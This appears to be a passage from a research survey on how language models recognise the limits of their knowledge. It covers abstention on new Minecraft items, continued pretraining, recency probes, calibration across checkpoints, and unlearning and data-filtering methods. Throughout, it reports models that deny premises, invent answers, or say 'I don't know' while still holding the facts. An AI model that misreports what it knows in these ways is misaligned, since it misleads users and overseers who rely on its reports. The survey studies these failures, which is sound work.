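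In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested how models respond to questions about things that really are too new for them. They used the video game Minecraft, whose makers regularly add items and whose players document them on a wiki. The researchers wrote 300 questions from wiki pages created after 31 March 2025 and 700 from the wiki as it stood on that date. They removed any question containing a year, a month or a word such as "new", so the models could not rely on date cues.

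One question asks how much protection copper horse armour gives. The answer is four points, but the wiki did not describe the item until July 2025. The researchers distinguish three kinds of response:

- **Abstention:** Gemma 4 31B said that its sources did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed.
- **Premise denial:** Qwen3 32B said that the game has no such item, so it would give zero points.
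- **Invention:** Llama 3.3 70B said eight points.

Having no information about something doesn't show that it doesn't exist, as with Brenda Johnston. Denying a premise for lack of information is therefore a mistake, although it may seem close to abstention because the model has apparently noticed that the item is unfamiliar. It would be the same mistake to say that the prime minister has no such child.

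When they had to rely on memory, 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, abstained in an average of only 17.1% of their responses to the 300 questions. They denied the question's premise in 32.4% and attempted an answer in nearly all the rest. Turning on extended reasoning significantly lowered abstention in eight of the 13 models that let users switch it on and off, and raised it in none. The models often denied the premise instead of admitting uncertainty.

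| Model | Abstains on later items, memory only | Abstains on later items, with wiki passages | Attempts questions on older material, memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 6.7% | 73.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, extended reasoning | 0.5% | 15.6% | 98.2% |

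Gemini 2.5 Flash had abstained on 99% of LLMLagBench's questions after its final drop, but many questions included dates and the prompt invited "I don't know" as an answer. The tests also covered different subjects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the dates. Still, the results show that a model that abstains almost perfectly on recent news may not do so on new things in general.

In the middle column, the models received five passages from the old version of the wiki, and average abstention rose to 56.4%. None of the passages contained the answer, but a list of leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, for example, makes the missing copper armour easier to notice. When the models could request up to two more searches, average abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B first abstained on a question about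 an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched further and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

Larger models answered more questions about the old material correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention. Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models whose developers had trained them to abstain. With wiki passages, one of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the questions about later items, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The training made it more cautious, but its trade-off between abstaining and answering was no better than what other models already achieved.

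Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as June 2026. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today's date, which the prompt also supplies. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check, including claims assumed in a user's question. The prompt also warns that earlier messages in a conversation may correctly give a different cutoff, because users can switch models partway through.

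A prompt can supply later facts as well. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose knowledge ends in May 2026, describes how the company suspended access to two other models that June, and states that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". Claude can therefore give the correct cutoff, and even describe events after it, without any internal signal of where its training data end. Telling models that the game may contain newer items might also reduce premise denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test this.

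## When new facts are added after training

A developer can also update a model by training it further, which puts the new facts in its weights instead of its prompt. Researchers call this continual learning when it happens in successive stages. It allows a clear test of whether a model knows where its knowledge ends, because the honest answer to the same question can change from one stage to the next.

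Suppose a developer trains a model on another year of news, including reports that the prime minister's child was born in Leeds. When asked where the child was born, the model should now answer "Leeds" instead of saying that its data end too early. If it has learned the fact but still declines to answer, its "I don't know" did not depend on what it knew. If it answers correctly but also invents birthplaces for children born after the new data end, it has stopped recognizing a cutoff instead of learning the later one.

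### How far the boundary moves

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. On true/false questions about events after the original cutoff, the effect varied widely by model: OLMo 2 7B gained 12.2 percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.9, and Llama 3.2 1B lost 1.1.

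These totals combine gains and losses. On those questions, OLMo 2 7B changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes must be guesses that happened to flip, since a guess on a true/false question is right half the time. But the models probably also forgot some facts, and a model that still claimed to know those facts would be wrong.

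Fine-tuning on new facts can cause similar losses. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on previously learned facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed steady when the researchers left out the new facts. To report its knowledge accurately after an update, a model would therefore have to stop claiming to know some old facts as well as start claiming to know new ones.

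A model may also learn a newer fact but not answer with it by default, as happened with Vietnam's redrawn map. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued pretraining Gemma 2 9B on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. Accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%.

### A trace of when the model learned about a name

*Fresh in memory* tested whether a model's activations change when it learns about someone new. The researchers replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with aliases such as "sjdhf" or "prickly cyan mouse" so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on short questions and answers about each group in turn, with five passes per group.

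They then gave the model a kind of question it had not practised, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations. Averaging these within each group gave six lists of numbers, c₁ to c₆. The researchers measured where each average lay along the direction from the first group to the last:

position of group i = cᵢ · (c₆ − c₁)

They averaged this direction over several runs and prompts. The first and last groups must lie far apart because they define the direction, but the other four need not fall in order between them. In four runs with different aliases, all six averages lay close to a straight line in the order of training. The four lines were also roughly parallel.

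Averages can be in order even if the individual aliases overlap too much to tell apart, so the researchers trained probes on 80% of the aliases in two groups and tested them on the rest. Probes distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, but neighbouring groups were harder to separate. When the model had trained on all six groups mixed from the start, the probes did no better than guessing.

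The researchers also measured all six groups after each stage, including groups the model had not yet trained on. The unseen groups lay at one end of the line, the newest group lay at the other, and groups from earlier stages lay in between. Once the model trained on a group, that group's average moved from the unseen end to the recent end, although the aliases and the test question had not changed. This is good evidence that the internal signal follows added knowledge. It also suggests that the features for known and unknown names may belong to a graded signal instead of a yes-or-no one.

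From the fourth stage on, the oldest group was indistinguishable from the unseen groups along the original direction. A direction running from the unseen groups to the seen groups still separated the oldest group from the unseen ones, and it also placed the seen groups in the order they were trained on. Depending on the direction it uses, a probe could therefore mistake facts learned early for facts never learned.

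### What the trace records

A group's position seems to depend partly on how recently the model trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on one of the six groups again, that group moved to the recent end. The amount of training also matters, since 15 passes through a group moved it further than five did.

Neither explanation is complete. The researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent. The probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the sixth fell to about 63% with the random aliases and 60% with the more natural ones, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

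Probes might instead be detecting how large the activations are or how confident the model is. The researchers checked this in a model trained in two stages. They grouped examples by their combination of values on six measures of the activations, including overall size, and kept equal numbers from each training stage in every group. A probe trained on this balanced set should fail if those measures explain the signal. At eight of the last ten token positions, balancing hurt the probe no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. It hurt the probe more at the other two, which were also the positions affected when the researchers balanced seven measures of the model's next-token scores.

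The researchers also sampled 20 continuations at each position and balanced the probe's examples by how uncertain and varied the continuations were. This lowered accuracy by several points at most positions, so confidence explains part of the signal, but much of the signal remains after balancing.

To test whether a model could report what the probes detected, the researchers fine-tuned a two-stage model to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in a random alias shows which stage it came from, so the fine-tuning must have connected the answers to information already in the model. However, the researchers did not show that a model can identify an alias's stage without this fine-tuning, or that its answers would stay accurate after a third stage.

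The experiments used artificial names and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The signal is also much weaker for individual facts. In another test, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes correctly identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal. Such a signal would be little help with the famous actor's new wedding, because the actor's name was already in the model's earlier training data. Training order also differs from historical order, so a model that has just trained on a book about 1890 would presumably register the people in it as recent.

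### Does confidence follow new knowledge?

A model's confidence can look accurate after an update even if it hasn't changed, because most questions stay about as easy or hard for the model as they were before. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, addressed this with contrast sets. These contain only questions that a model answers correctly at one point in its training and incorrectly at another, so a fixed judgement about a question's difficulty can't be right both times.

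They used saved versions of OLMo 3 and Marin models from different points in pretraining. They trained some methods of estimating confidence only on earlier versions, then tested them on later ones. The next table gives results for OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions. The last column shows how often the correct answer received more confidence than the wrong one. This figure is calculated from the published scores, with ties counted as half, and gives equal weight to questions the model had learned to answer and questions it had begun to get wrong.

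| Source of the confidence | AUROC, all questions | Correct answer favoured, changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier confidence, copied | 0.84 | 50% |
| Probability of the model's own answer | 0.88 | 65% |
| Training on earlier versions | 0.88 | 67% |
| The same, but an earlier version judges the later answers | 0.87 | 66% |
| Training on the later versions | 0.89 | 69% |

Copied confidence doesn't reflect what the model has learned since. It still does well on the full set, but it is useless on the changed questions.

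The estimator trained on earlier versions seems much better, at 67%, but an earlier version of the model reached 66% when judging the later model's answers, so the later model's own activations added almost nothing. The earlier version could do this because the answers had changed along with the knowledge, and a model can sometimes recognise a right answer that it would not have produced. For Marin 8B and the larger OLMo 3 model, using the later model's activations made the trained estimator slightly or clearly worse on this measure. With the method that uses the probability of the model's own answer, the later versions of both OLMo models favoured correct answers more often than earlier versions judging the same answers, but the later version of Marin did not.

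Wang and colleagues suggest that many different rules can give good confidence estimates on one version of a model, but only some of them also work on the next version. To test this, they trained an estimator on two versions at once, with correct labels for one and random labels for the other. The estimator worked well on the version with correct labels and generally failed on the other, so an estimator can do well on one version without learning a rule that works on both.

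Training on several versions raised Marin 8B's AUROC on the changed questions from 0.64 to 0.81, though this may overstate the benefit. Later versions are usually right when two versions disagree, so always trusting the later one gives 0.78 on that test. On the measure that removes this advantage, the improvement was negligible.

Under some conditions, a model's reports about its behaviour keep up with changes in that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour while it was changing. When at least 70% of the training labels matched the model's current behaviour, its explanations fit that behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they fit neither well. By analogy, a model trained to abstain might still do so correctly after a small update that leaves most of its abstention labels true. The analogy is loose because these models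 kept training on explanations throughout the change, whereas abstention training usually ends before an update begins.

### Inserting events from the 2030s

Adding facts can also make a model stop abstaining when it lacks the answer. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that abstained on certain unfamiliar subjects, but confidently made up answers about them after being fine-tuned on unrelated facts. A developer who wants to prevent this therefore has to train the model to keep abstaining on subjects it still hasn't learned.

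Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tried this with ParallelEvents, a benchmark of 41 invented events from 2030 to 2035, including a football World Cup, elections and natural disasters. In one, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan and causes floods in Okinawa. No existing model can have learned about these events. They also contradict less of what a model has already learned than an edit placing the United Kingdom in Oceania would.

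Their training method, Synapse, has two main parts. GPT-4.1 first writes news articles about the events, and the model learns to predict their text. The model then trains with DPO, the preference method described earlier, on pairs of responses like these:

| Question | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| About an inserted fact | Reasons its way to the answer | Gives an outdated or invented answer, or abstains |
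| About an event from 2030–2035 that is absent from the data | Says it has no record of the event | Invents an answer |
| About an event from 2036 or later | Says the event is after its cutoff of December 2035 | Invents an answer |
| About an unrecorded detail, such as the temperature during a hurricane | Says what it knows about the event, then abstains | Invents the detail |

In about 40% of the event pairs, the preferred response is to abstain. The model also trains on general preference data from Tulu 3, a public collection, to preserve its other abilities.

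After inserting 542 facts, the researchers tested three models on questions about the events and on 258 questions about absent events and unrecorded details.

| Model | Correct on inserted events | Abstains on missing facts, before | Event training only | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 65% | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79% | 67% | 72% | 75% |

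Llama's result is what we would expect if the boundary had moved. It could not have known the inserted events before the training, but afterwards it answered most questions about them correctly and still abstained on 83% of the questions about missing facts. It could not have separated the two groups by year alone, because many of the missing events fall in the same years as the inserted ones. It could have used its familiarity with the inserted names, which would be a legitimate signal because it depends on what the model has learned.

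Of the other models, Gemma abstained more often than before, but OLMo's abstention rate fell by 11 points, so the claim that the general data "largely maintains" abstention does not fit OLMo well. Zheng and colleagues also give one rate for all the missing facts, and that rate could include many easy cases in which the model only had to notice a date after 2035.

### The same facts with different rates of abstention

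The researchers varied how they trained Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller experiment with 150 facts. Before this training, the model abstained on 82.9% of the questions about missing facts.

| Training | Correct on inserted events | Abstains on missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 70.5% | 1.4% |
| Articles and event pairs | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| General pairs, then event pairs | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| Event pairs, then general pairs | 85.6% | 82.9% or 70.0% |
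| Both kinds of pair, alternating every step | 89.5% | 2.9% |
| Both kinds of pair, alternating in longer blocks | 77.9% | 82.9% |

The fourth row has two abstention rates because the paper gives different figures for what appears to be the same training. All the rates are multiples of 1/70, so the test probably had only 70 questions and small differences mean little.

After training on articles alone, the model abstained on apparently one question in 70. It had learned about 15 disasters and begun to answer questions about others that never happened. This is the failure SEAT describes, and it shows how easily new knowledge can remove an existing habit of abstaining.

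The models in the last two rows were trained on the same two sets of preference pairs. When the researchers alternated between the sets at every step, the model answered the most questions about inserted events correctly but almost never abstained. When they switched in longer blocks, abstention returned to 82.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that mixing the sets at every step dilutes the abstention examples. Models trained on the same facts can therefore differ greatly in how often they abstain when a fact is missing, depending on the training schedule.

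Raising the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53%, while accuracy on the inserted events fell by 6.2%.

### When "I don't know" outlives the gap

The opposite failure is a model that keeps declining to answer after someone has supplied the answer. Zheng and colleagues report this failure in Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested with several methods that look up relevant facts in a graph and put them in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The model abstained 72.5% of the time and was right only 17.1% of the time. The researchers say that it abstained even when the relevant facts were present, but also that the methods often failed to retrieve them. When retrieval failed, "I don't know" was the honest answer, so not all of the 72.5% was needless abstention.

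Simpler methods that put facts directly in the prompt give a cleaner test. The models answered 90.9% of the questions about single facts correctly, so they evidently do answer questions about the 2030s when given the information. However, they abstained on 44.1% of the questions about an event's consequences. For example, a question might ask what happened to tourism in Okinawa after the typhoon. The prompt describes the storm but not the tourism, so the model has to infer that visitor numbers fell. Some of these abstentions may be a leftover habit, but others may occur because the models avoid stating inferences as facts.

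Ordinary fine-tuning also left models with low accuracy and high abstention. It raised the predicted probability of only 26% of the new answers, compared with 94% for Synapse. This suggests that the models were right to decline because they had not absorbed most of the new facts, rather than that abstention was masking what they knew.

These studies therefore give stronger evidence that updates can erase a model's tendency to abstain than that a model keeps abstaining after it learns the missing facts. To demonstrate the second failure, researchers could train a model to decline questions about certain invented people, then train it on plain documents about half of them. A multiple-choice test would show whether it had learned the new facts. If it could pick the right birthplaces but still declined the open questions, it would be abstaining despite knowing the answers. The broader claim that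 models memorise refusals depends on tests like this.

### Does the stated date move too?

An update should also change the date a model gives for the end of its data. The closest evidence comes from the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested. After the second stage of pretraining, the models' verb tenses implied a later year, but the year they stated fell from 2015 to 2011 in the smaller model and stayed at 2016 in the larger one. The smaller model's answers varied so much that the drop is weak evidence of a real change. Only fine-tuning brought the stated year to 2023.

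This suggests a problem for developers who update a model and then reuse their old fine-tuning data. Öncel and colleagues updated OLMo 2 7B with web pages from as late as June 2025, then fine-tuned it on Tulu 3, the collection behind the model's usual fine-tuning data. The model retained the new knowledge after fine-tuning. They did not ask it for the year or its cutoff, but if it behaved like van Adrichem and colleagues' models, it would still have given 2023 as the current year.

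Synapse shows how a developer can change the stated cutoff directly, by rewarding responses that give it as December 2035. That is the correct end date for the inserted events, but it is misleading as a general cutoff. Llama 3.1's original data end in December 2023, and Synapse adds nothing about 2024 to 2029 and only a few dozen events after that. A user told "December 2035" would reasonably expect the model to have information about a 2027 election. An accurate answer would give 2023 as the main cutoff and mention the small, separate set of events from the 2030s.

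## When facts are removed

Developers sometimes need to remove facts from a model. European data protection law lets people request deletion of their personal data, and some developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

The most reliable way to remove the private citizen's details is to train a new model without them, but this costs far too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning instead changes the existing model, using a forget set that covers the facts to remove and a retain set that covers the knowledge to keep.

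### Three ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods minimise a loss with two parts:

total loss = average forget loss on the forget set + λ × average retain loss on the retain set

The retain loss, usually the ordinary prediction loss, keeps the model good at everything else, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Gu and colleagues divide the methods into three families by forget loss.

One family of methods trains the model to decline. It minimises −log π(y | x), where x is a question about a removed fact, y is a phrase such as "I don't know", and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that phrase in response to the question. The model should then answer "I don't know" when asked where the citizen was born. But this loss doesn't directly train the model to forget the birthplace, so the model can learn to give the phrase while still retaining the fact.

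Another family raises the model's loss on the forget set, which is the reverse of ordinary training. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the model learns to give the correct city less and less probability. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

where π is the probability the model now gives the correct answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a constant. Under either loss, the model should output anything except the right city. Another city would do, and so would gibberish.

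Methods in the third family scramble the model's internal features. The best known, RMU, minimises the average of

‖M(t) − c·u‖²

over the tokens t of the forget set, where M(t) is the list of activations at a middle layer, u is a random direction and c is a constant. Later layers then receive noise where they used to receive information about the citizen. The loss doesn't specify what they should produce from it, and since they have learned to complete sentences, the likely result is a fluent invention.

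None of these methods leaves a record that something is missing. The first attaches a phrase to certain questions, and the others leave a lower probability or some noise. The model may still recognise the citizen's name. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in one case study, the mechanism for recognising a known name appeared to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. If unlearning damages only the retrieval, the model will treat the citizen as it treats the famous actor whose wedding it never learned about.

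Training a model without the data doesn't make it admit ignorance either. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, asked models for the date of an invented contract between two companies. The correct answer was 06-02-1998, and a model trained without that contract answered 05-09-2002. Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely the resulting model resembles such a retrained model, so a made-up date can count as success. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, object to this standard for the same reason. In their tests, the method that came closest to a retrained model produced a model that answered that an invented author from Brussels was born in London.

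### Nine methods tested for honesty

Gu and colleagues call an unlearned model honest if it loses the facts, consistently admits it doesn't know them, and stays as capable and as honest as before on the retain set.

They tested nine methods on Zephyr-7B and repeated some of the tests on Llama-3-8B (called Qwen3 8B in one passage of the paper). One method trains the model to refuse, three scramble its features and five raise its loss. The forget set was biology text related to weapons, and the researchers measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. They also asked roughly 1,200 questions without answer options and counted abstentions with a program that searched for phrases such as "I'm not confident". Measured against GPT-4.1-mini's judgements, the program caught 91% of abstentions, and 88% of the responses it flagged were abstentions.

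The refusal method, IDK+AP, produced masked knowledge. On Llama, it raised abstention from 5.9% to 15.0%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.1% to 70.7%. Zephyr showed the same pattern with more abstention, and its instruction-following score fell from 99% to 27%.

RMU had the opposite problem. It removed most of the tested knowledge from Zephyr and did no harm to the model's general knowledge, but the model then abstained on only 1.4% of the open questions, slightly less than the 1.9% before unlearning. This is a real gap that the model doesn't acknowledge. The made-up description of the painkiller Vioxx came from an RMU model. (Removed knowledge can sometimes be recovered, so even a score near chance doesn't prove that a fact is gone.)

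Four of the five methods that raise the loss ruined the model. Zephyr originally got 1,591 answers right on a general question set, but only 53 after each of these four methods. After the fifth, SimNPO, it got 1,332 right.

Gu and colleagues blame losses that can grow without limit. That is true of gradient ascent, because every halving of the correct answer's probability raises the loss by the same amount, so the training never has a reason to stop. It isn't true of NPO. The strength with which NPO pushes the answer down is proportional to

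2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = π/π₀

With β = 1, this falls from 1 at the start to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. Chen and colleagues chose a loss of this form for their own method because its effect weakens in this way. Gu and colleagues downloaded the NPO models already trained, so the damage to them may have more to do with how they were trained.

### Three controls for "I don't know"

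The ruined models seemed unusually honest when the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, to the multiple-choice questions. They chose it far more often than most other models did. The researchers used three controls to test whether these answers were meaningful.

In the first test, the researchers changed the text of option E from "I don't know" to "I like the weather in California." A model that chose E for its meaning should then stop choosing it. The Llama model trained with NPO chose E 71.0% of the time with "I don't know" and 71.1% with the weather sentence. The original Llama model chose it 12.1% and 2.4% of the time, so its choice did depend on the text.

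The second control moved the extra option to a random position among the five. A model that ignores the text and prefers a particular letter should now choose the extra option about 20% of the time.

| Model | Chooses "I don't know", shuffled | Chooses the irrelevant sentence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| IDK+AP | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |
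| GradDiff | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |

All the unlearned models chose "I don't know" and the irrelevant sentence close to 20% of the time each, so their "I don't know" was mostly an effect of position. The original model chose "I don't know" least often, but its choices depended most on the meaning. It preferred "I don't know" to the irrelevant sentence by about six percentage points, and no other model did so by more than three. Unlearning therefore seems to have weakened whatever ability the model had to use this option sensibly.

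The third control applies to open questions. After a model abstained, the researchers asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, and told it to answer yes or no. A "yes" or another abstention counted as standing by its abstention. The table includes two models trained with ReVa, the researchers' own method.

| Zephyr-7B after | Abstains at first | Still abstains after second question | Share of abstentions kept |
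|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| BLUR (scrambles features) | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| RMU, then refusal training (RMU+IDK) | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

The RMU+IDK result is the most informative. RMU had already removed most of the knowledge, so the model's first "I don't know" was usually true. The model still abandoned that answer more than half the time under very mild pressure. The refusal training had taught it to say "I don't know" in its first reply but not to keep to that answer in its second.

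The yes-or-no question has its own weakness, because a model that always says "yes" would pass. Asking the reverse question, whether the model is sure it does know, would show how much this affects the results.

### Moving forgotten questions towards "I don't know"

ReVa is a small change to RMU. Where RMU pushes activations on the forget set towards a random direction, ReVa pushes them towards a direction associated with not knowing. To find it, Gu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith. They gave these to a model that had already been through RMU, along with firm instructions to admit uncertainty, and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. The average over the 20 questions is a vector r, and the new forget loss is the average of

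‖M(t) − c·r‖²

The researchers tried four layers and got the best results at layer 18 of 32. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

The model then abstained on 61% of the open questions and on 45% after the second question. Its general knowledge was intact, with 1,592 correct answers. In a longer test with five rounds of reworded questions, abstention fell from 64% to 52%, 41%, 32% and 25%. It fell by about a fifth from each round to the next, with no sign of a set of questions on which the model would always abstain.

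ReVa hardly helped on multiple choice. The model chose "I don't know" on 3.3% of questions before unlearning and 7.2% with ReVa (another table in the paper gives 3.2% instead of 7.2% for what seems to be the same model). Without that option, it got only 31% right, so it was mostly guessing, yet it rarely chose "I don't know" when it could. A model that had learned that it lacked these facts should indicate this in both formats.

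### Self-knowledge or a better-placed refusal?

One of the researchers' checks seems to support self-knowledge. When they applied ReVa to a model that had not been through RMU, abstention stayed at about 2%. The same training therefore produced many more abstentions when the knowledge was gone than when it was intact, as we would expect if abstention depended on a real gap. But accuracy also stayed at 65%, and most other scores hardly moved. The main exception was how often the model kept its multiple-choice answer when asked to reconsider, which fell from 87% to 31%. So the training affected the intact model, but it may have been too weak to make it abstain. If so, we can learn little from this check about what the abstentions depend on.

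ReVa's training also never tests which facts the model has lost. It pushes all text from the forget set towards r, including any facts that survived RMU, so the model could learn to abstain on anything that resembles that text.

*LUNAR*, an earlier method, shows how little an "I cannot determine" may have to do with ignorance. Shen and colleagues compute

v = average activations on reference prompts − average activations on the forget set

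and train a single layer to shift the activations of forgotten questions by v. The reference prompts can be questions about invented countries and creatures, which the model already declines for lack of knowledge, or harmful requests, which it refuses for safety. Both worked about equally well. On well-known facts such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, Llama 2 7B stopped giving any part of the right answer and kept at least 98% of its score on other facts. The researchers also choose which layer to change partly by looking for responses that mention missing information and avoiding those that mention danger. With the harmful prompts, then, the method borrows the state behind a safety refusal and selects a version that sounds like ignorance.

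*RULE* (2025) explicitly aims to teach the model which questions to refuse. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for declining questions on the forget list and for answering similar questions that are not on it. The reward depends on whether a question is on the list, regardless of what the model knows.

Such a boundary can still be quite precise. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains models to answer "No idea" about chosen historical topics, then tests them on 400 questions about neighbouring topics, each worded ten ways. The model wrongly declined, or repeated fragments of a refusal, in 4.2% of responses. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. This precision is useful, but a model could achieve it just by learning which questions fall within a topic.

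Reteaching the model half of the removed facts, as in the test proposed earlier for invented people, would help separate the two explanations.

### Training the forgetting and the admission separately

Chen and colleagues give each goal its own loss. Their models take images as well as text, and the facts to remove are about invented people with photographs. The first loss lowers the probability of only the words that carry the fact, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". The second trains the model to respond like a frozen copy of itself that is given an instruction that the information is unavailable. The copy can still produce the name and tends to complete it once the first part has appeared, so the researchers block those tokens from its output.

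The table compares each model before and after this training. Overlap measures how similar the model's open answers are to the correct ones. In every column, lower numbers mean more forgetting.

| Model | Multiple choice, trained questions | Multiple choice, separate test set | Overlap, trained questions | Overlap, separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49% → 2% | 49% → 8% | 0.60 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.35 |
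| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% → 5% | 61% → 40% | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% → 19% | 42% → 36% | 0.57 → 0.00 | 0.23 → 0.20 |

On the trained questions, the first two models score far below chance. Either they decline to choose or they avoid the right answer, and avoiding it would break the researchers' rule that the answer must not end up last. On the separate test set, the open answers overlap with the correct ones about as much as before. Abstaining should have reduced that overlap to near zero, so both the forgetting and the abstention probably depend heavily on the trained questions.

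Tan and colleagues reduce the model's attention to the words that carry a fact, and report that this removes invented answers completely. When asked where the author from Brussels was born, their model replied, "Nobody knows." This is a false claim about the world, when the model could only report that it did not know. Some models made a similar error when they answered that Minecraft had no copper horse armour. The evaluation evidently did not count the Brussels answer as invented. On reworded questions, 5–7% of answers were invented, and the researchers acknowledge that traces of the facts may remain in the model.

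Models that reason before answering can reveal a fact in their reasoning even when the final answer doesn't. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared ways of training such models to decline. Training on reasoning that led plausibly to uncertainty scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, while training on a flat refusal inside the reasoning scored 0.48. But the model learns this reasoning from examples written to end in "I don't know", so the reasoning may not describe why the fact is missing.

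*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) suppresses facts without changing the model's weights. A separate classifier checks the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals a fact from the forget set, the software cuts the text there, inserts a trained vector that steers the model towards declining, and lets it continue. The system declined every question about the forget set and invented nothing. The model still holds all the facts, so these answers are all masked knowledge.

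### Gaps made by leaving text out

Instead of removing knowledge from a trained model, developers can filter it out of the data before pretraining. Researchers then know where the gap in the model's knowledge came from, as they do with the models trained only on old texts, but the gap covers a chosen topic instead of a time period.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained terms linked to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the last. The filtering did not reduce the models' general ability, but on the removed topic they did no better than guessing when the researchers scored each possible answer separately.

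Ordinary multiple-choice questions would have hidden part of this result, because always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used the 868 questions left after dropping any that three other models could answer from the options alone. After unlearning, too, a score above 25% may reflect clues in the options rather than knowledge that survived.

The filtered models lacked the facts but could still understand and use them when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Their gap is therefore more like the one about the prime minister's child than the noise that RMU leaves. The models had no instruction tuning, and the tests measured what they could answer but did not check whether they would report a gap.

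Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did test this. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without medical knowledge, in three ways:

- **Document filtering** drops whole documents about medicine.
- **Token removal** keeps the documents but replaces each medical word or phrase with a marker for hidden text.
- **Loss masking** leaves the medical words visible but never trains the model to predict them.

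After ordinary chat training, the filtered models did not disclose that they lacked medical knowledge. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Yet the models' activations still separated medical words from other words almost as well as those of an unfiltered model. This separation could have served as a signal for when to disclose the gap, but the models had not been trained to use it that way.

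The researchers then fine-tuned the largest models to decline health questions and answer ordinary requests. The token-removal model declined new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining notably more of the other requests. The document-filtering model learned the distinction poorly, declining ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The token-removal model may have learned to abstain more easily because, unlike the loss-masking model, it had hardly ever processed medical words. A lack of knowledge alone does not seem to explain the difference, since the loss-masking model also scored near chance on two medical exams but declined health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model learned to separate trained from untrained tokens. Consistent with this, activations from filtered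 models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, both of which had been filtered out.

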